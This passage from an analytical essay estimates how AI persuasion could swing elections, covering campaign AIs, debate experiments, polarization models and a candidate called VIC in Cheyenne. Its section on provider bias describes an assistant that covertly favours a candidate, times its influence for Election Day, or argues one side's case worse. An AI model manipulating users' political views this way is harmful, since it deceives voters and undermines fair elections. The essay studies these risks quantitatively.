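One campaign may also have a better AI. Suppose A's AI has an effect of 4 points and B's has an effect of about 2.5, which matches the ratio between the strongest and weakest of the leading models that Chen and colleagues compared. A then gains 667 votes and loses 421, for a net gain of 246, enough to overturn a margin of only 0.05 points.

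Reaching more people would help A more than having a better AI. If both sides had the same AI but A reached 10% of voters and B reached 5%, A would come out 667 votes ahead. Hackenburg and colleagues note that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so exposure can matter more than persuasive skill. B could also easily improve a weaker AI by changing its instructions. In the comparison of models, changing GPT-5's instructions made a bigger difference than replacing the weakest model with the strongest.

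This probably favours campaigns that already have money and large contact lists, but Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small groups compete with rich ones. A candidate who can't afford canvassers would benefit, but would still have to pay to find people willing to talk.

### Hearing both sides

In the election experiments, each voter heard from only one of the rival AIs. Experiments on AI debate come closer to a real contest. Two AIs defend opposite answers to a factual question, and a person decides which is right. A comparison group hears from a single AI that has to defend one answer, whether or not it is correct.

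*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested this with questions about a story. When the persuaders were human, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one person. When the persuaders were AIs, the figures were 78% and 80%, which was not a statistically significant difference. One reason was that the AIs of the time were bad at defending wrong answers, so hearing only one of them did less harm. The AIs also quoted much less useful evidence from the story than people did.

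Later models are better persuaders, and later results are more favourable to debate. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue over disputed factual claims, with sources, and let judges question either one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gave each AI three turns of up to 100 words. Both titles report that debate helped human judges. The word limit may matter for elections because it stops the AI from overwhelming a person with claims.

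But these questions have right answers, unlike many choices between candidates. To learn how rival AI campaigners affect votes, researchers could randomly assign voters to talk with candidate A's AI, candidate B's AI, both or neither, and vary the order. If the effects simply add up, people who talk to both should vote like people who talk to neither. Campaigns would gain by reaching voters early if the first conversation has more influence, and by waiting if the last one does. Waiting would also leave less time for the effect to fade.

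Competition might also change how divided campaigns want voters to be over several elections. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models two rival elites who can pay to shift public opinion. Both benefit from a nearly even split, because a small push is then enough to change the majority. But each also wants to leave opinion where changing it would be expensive for its rival. Cheaper persuasion can therefore make a society more or less polarised, depending on which motive is stronger. The model assumes that paying for persuasion works, so it can't be used to estimate how large either effect would be.

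### When the provider takes a side

A company with a popular assistant already has an audience. If 30% of voters used an assistant that covertly favoured A, and it had the 1-point effect estimated in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, about 3,000 of every million voters would switch from B to A. A would then win only if B's lead had been under 0.6 points.

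This calculation needs no further discount for persuasion that fades or for people who never mention politics, because the experiment measured opinions at the end of the eight weeks and included everyone who had the covert assistant, even if it never raised politics with them.

The 1-point estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which means anything from losing 4,800 votes to gaining 11,100. A gain at the top of that range would be enough to reverse A's 1.5-point defeat.

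The number of switches would probably be lower than 3,000. The experimental assistant argued against each person's own view, so everyone it talked to could move towards the position it argued for. An assistant that favoured A would also talk to people who already supported A and so could not switch to A. If they were half of its users, the figure would fall to 1,500.

Good timing could partly make up for this. The effect on opinion was about three times the average among participants who had a conversation suited to the hidden message within a day of the final survey. Those participants were not a random group, so the comparison is only suggestive. But people ask assistants about elections most often on Election Day, when an effect would have hardly any time to fade before they vote.

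A company could also favour A without changing its own assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for, which gives them influence even when both campaigns have equal access. If the two campaigns rent the same model and it argues B's case half as well, A gains 667 votes and loses about 333. B's staff could discover this by testing the model, then move to another supplier or an open model. They would find it much harder to respond to bias in an assistant that voters had chosen themselves, because they wouldn't see what it told those voters.

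### Starting from a few per cent

In all these scenarios, the candidate was already close to winning. An AI candidate usually starts much further behind. If A had 3% of a million votes, a majority would require another 470,001, about 63 times as many switches as in the first example. If an AI talked to every voter, moved four in a hundred to A, and none of the effect faded, A would rise from 3% to 7%.

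In Cheyenne, Victor Miller won 327 of 11,041 votes. He needed 5,194 more for a majority, or 48% of the people who had voted for somebody else. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the same share of a policy's opponents supported it after talking with an AI. For VIC to persuade that share, everyone who voted for somebody else would have had to talk with it, and it would have had to be as good at winning votes as those AIs were at changing opinions on policy. The voters it persuaded would also have had to stay persuaded until they voted, and to accept an AI as mayor.

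He could have come first without a majority, but if he had taken votes only from Patrick Collins, who had 57%, he would still have needed about 27% of all voters to switch. That is nearly seven times the 4-point effect, even assuming the AI reached every voter and the effect didn't fade.

The two kinds of victory would also differ in how easy they are to detect. A gain of 667 votes in a million is far too small to show up in opinion polls, so nobody could confirm afterwards that AI had decided the race. Any other small influence, such as rain in one city, could also have decided it. A rise from 3% to a majority would be obvious in the polls long before the vote, giving rivals time to respond.

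The formula may make such a rise look harder than it is, because it treats each voter separately. Some people who like a minor candidate vote for someone else because they think the candidate can't win. If AI conversations lifted a candidate from 3% to 15%, those people might vote for that candidate after all, and journalists would start to notice. Many of the later votes would come from people who had never talked to the AI.
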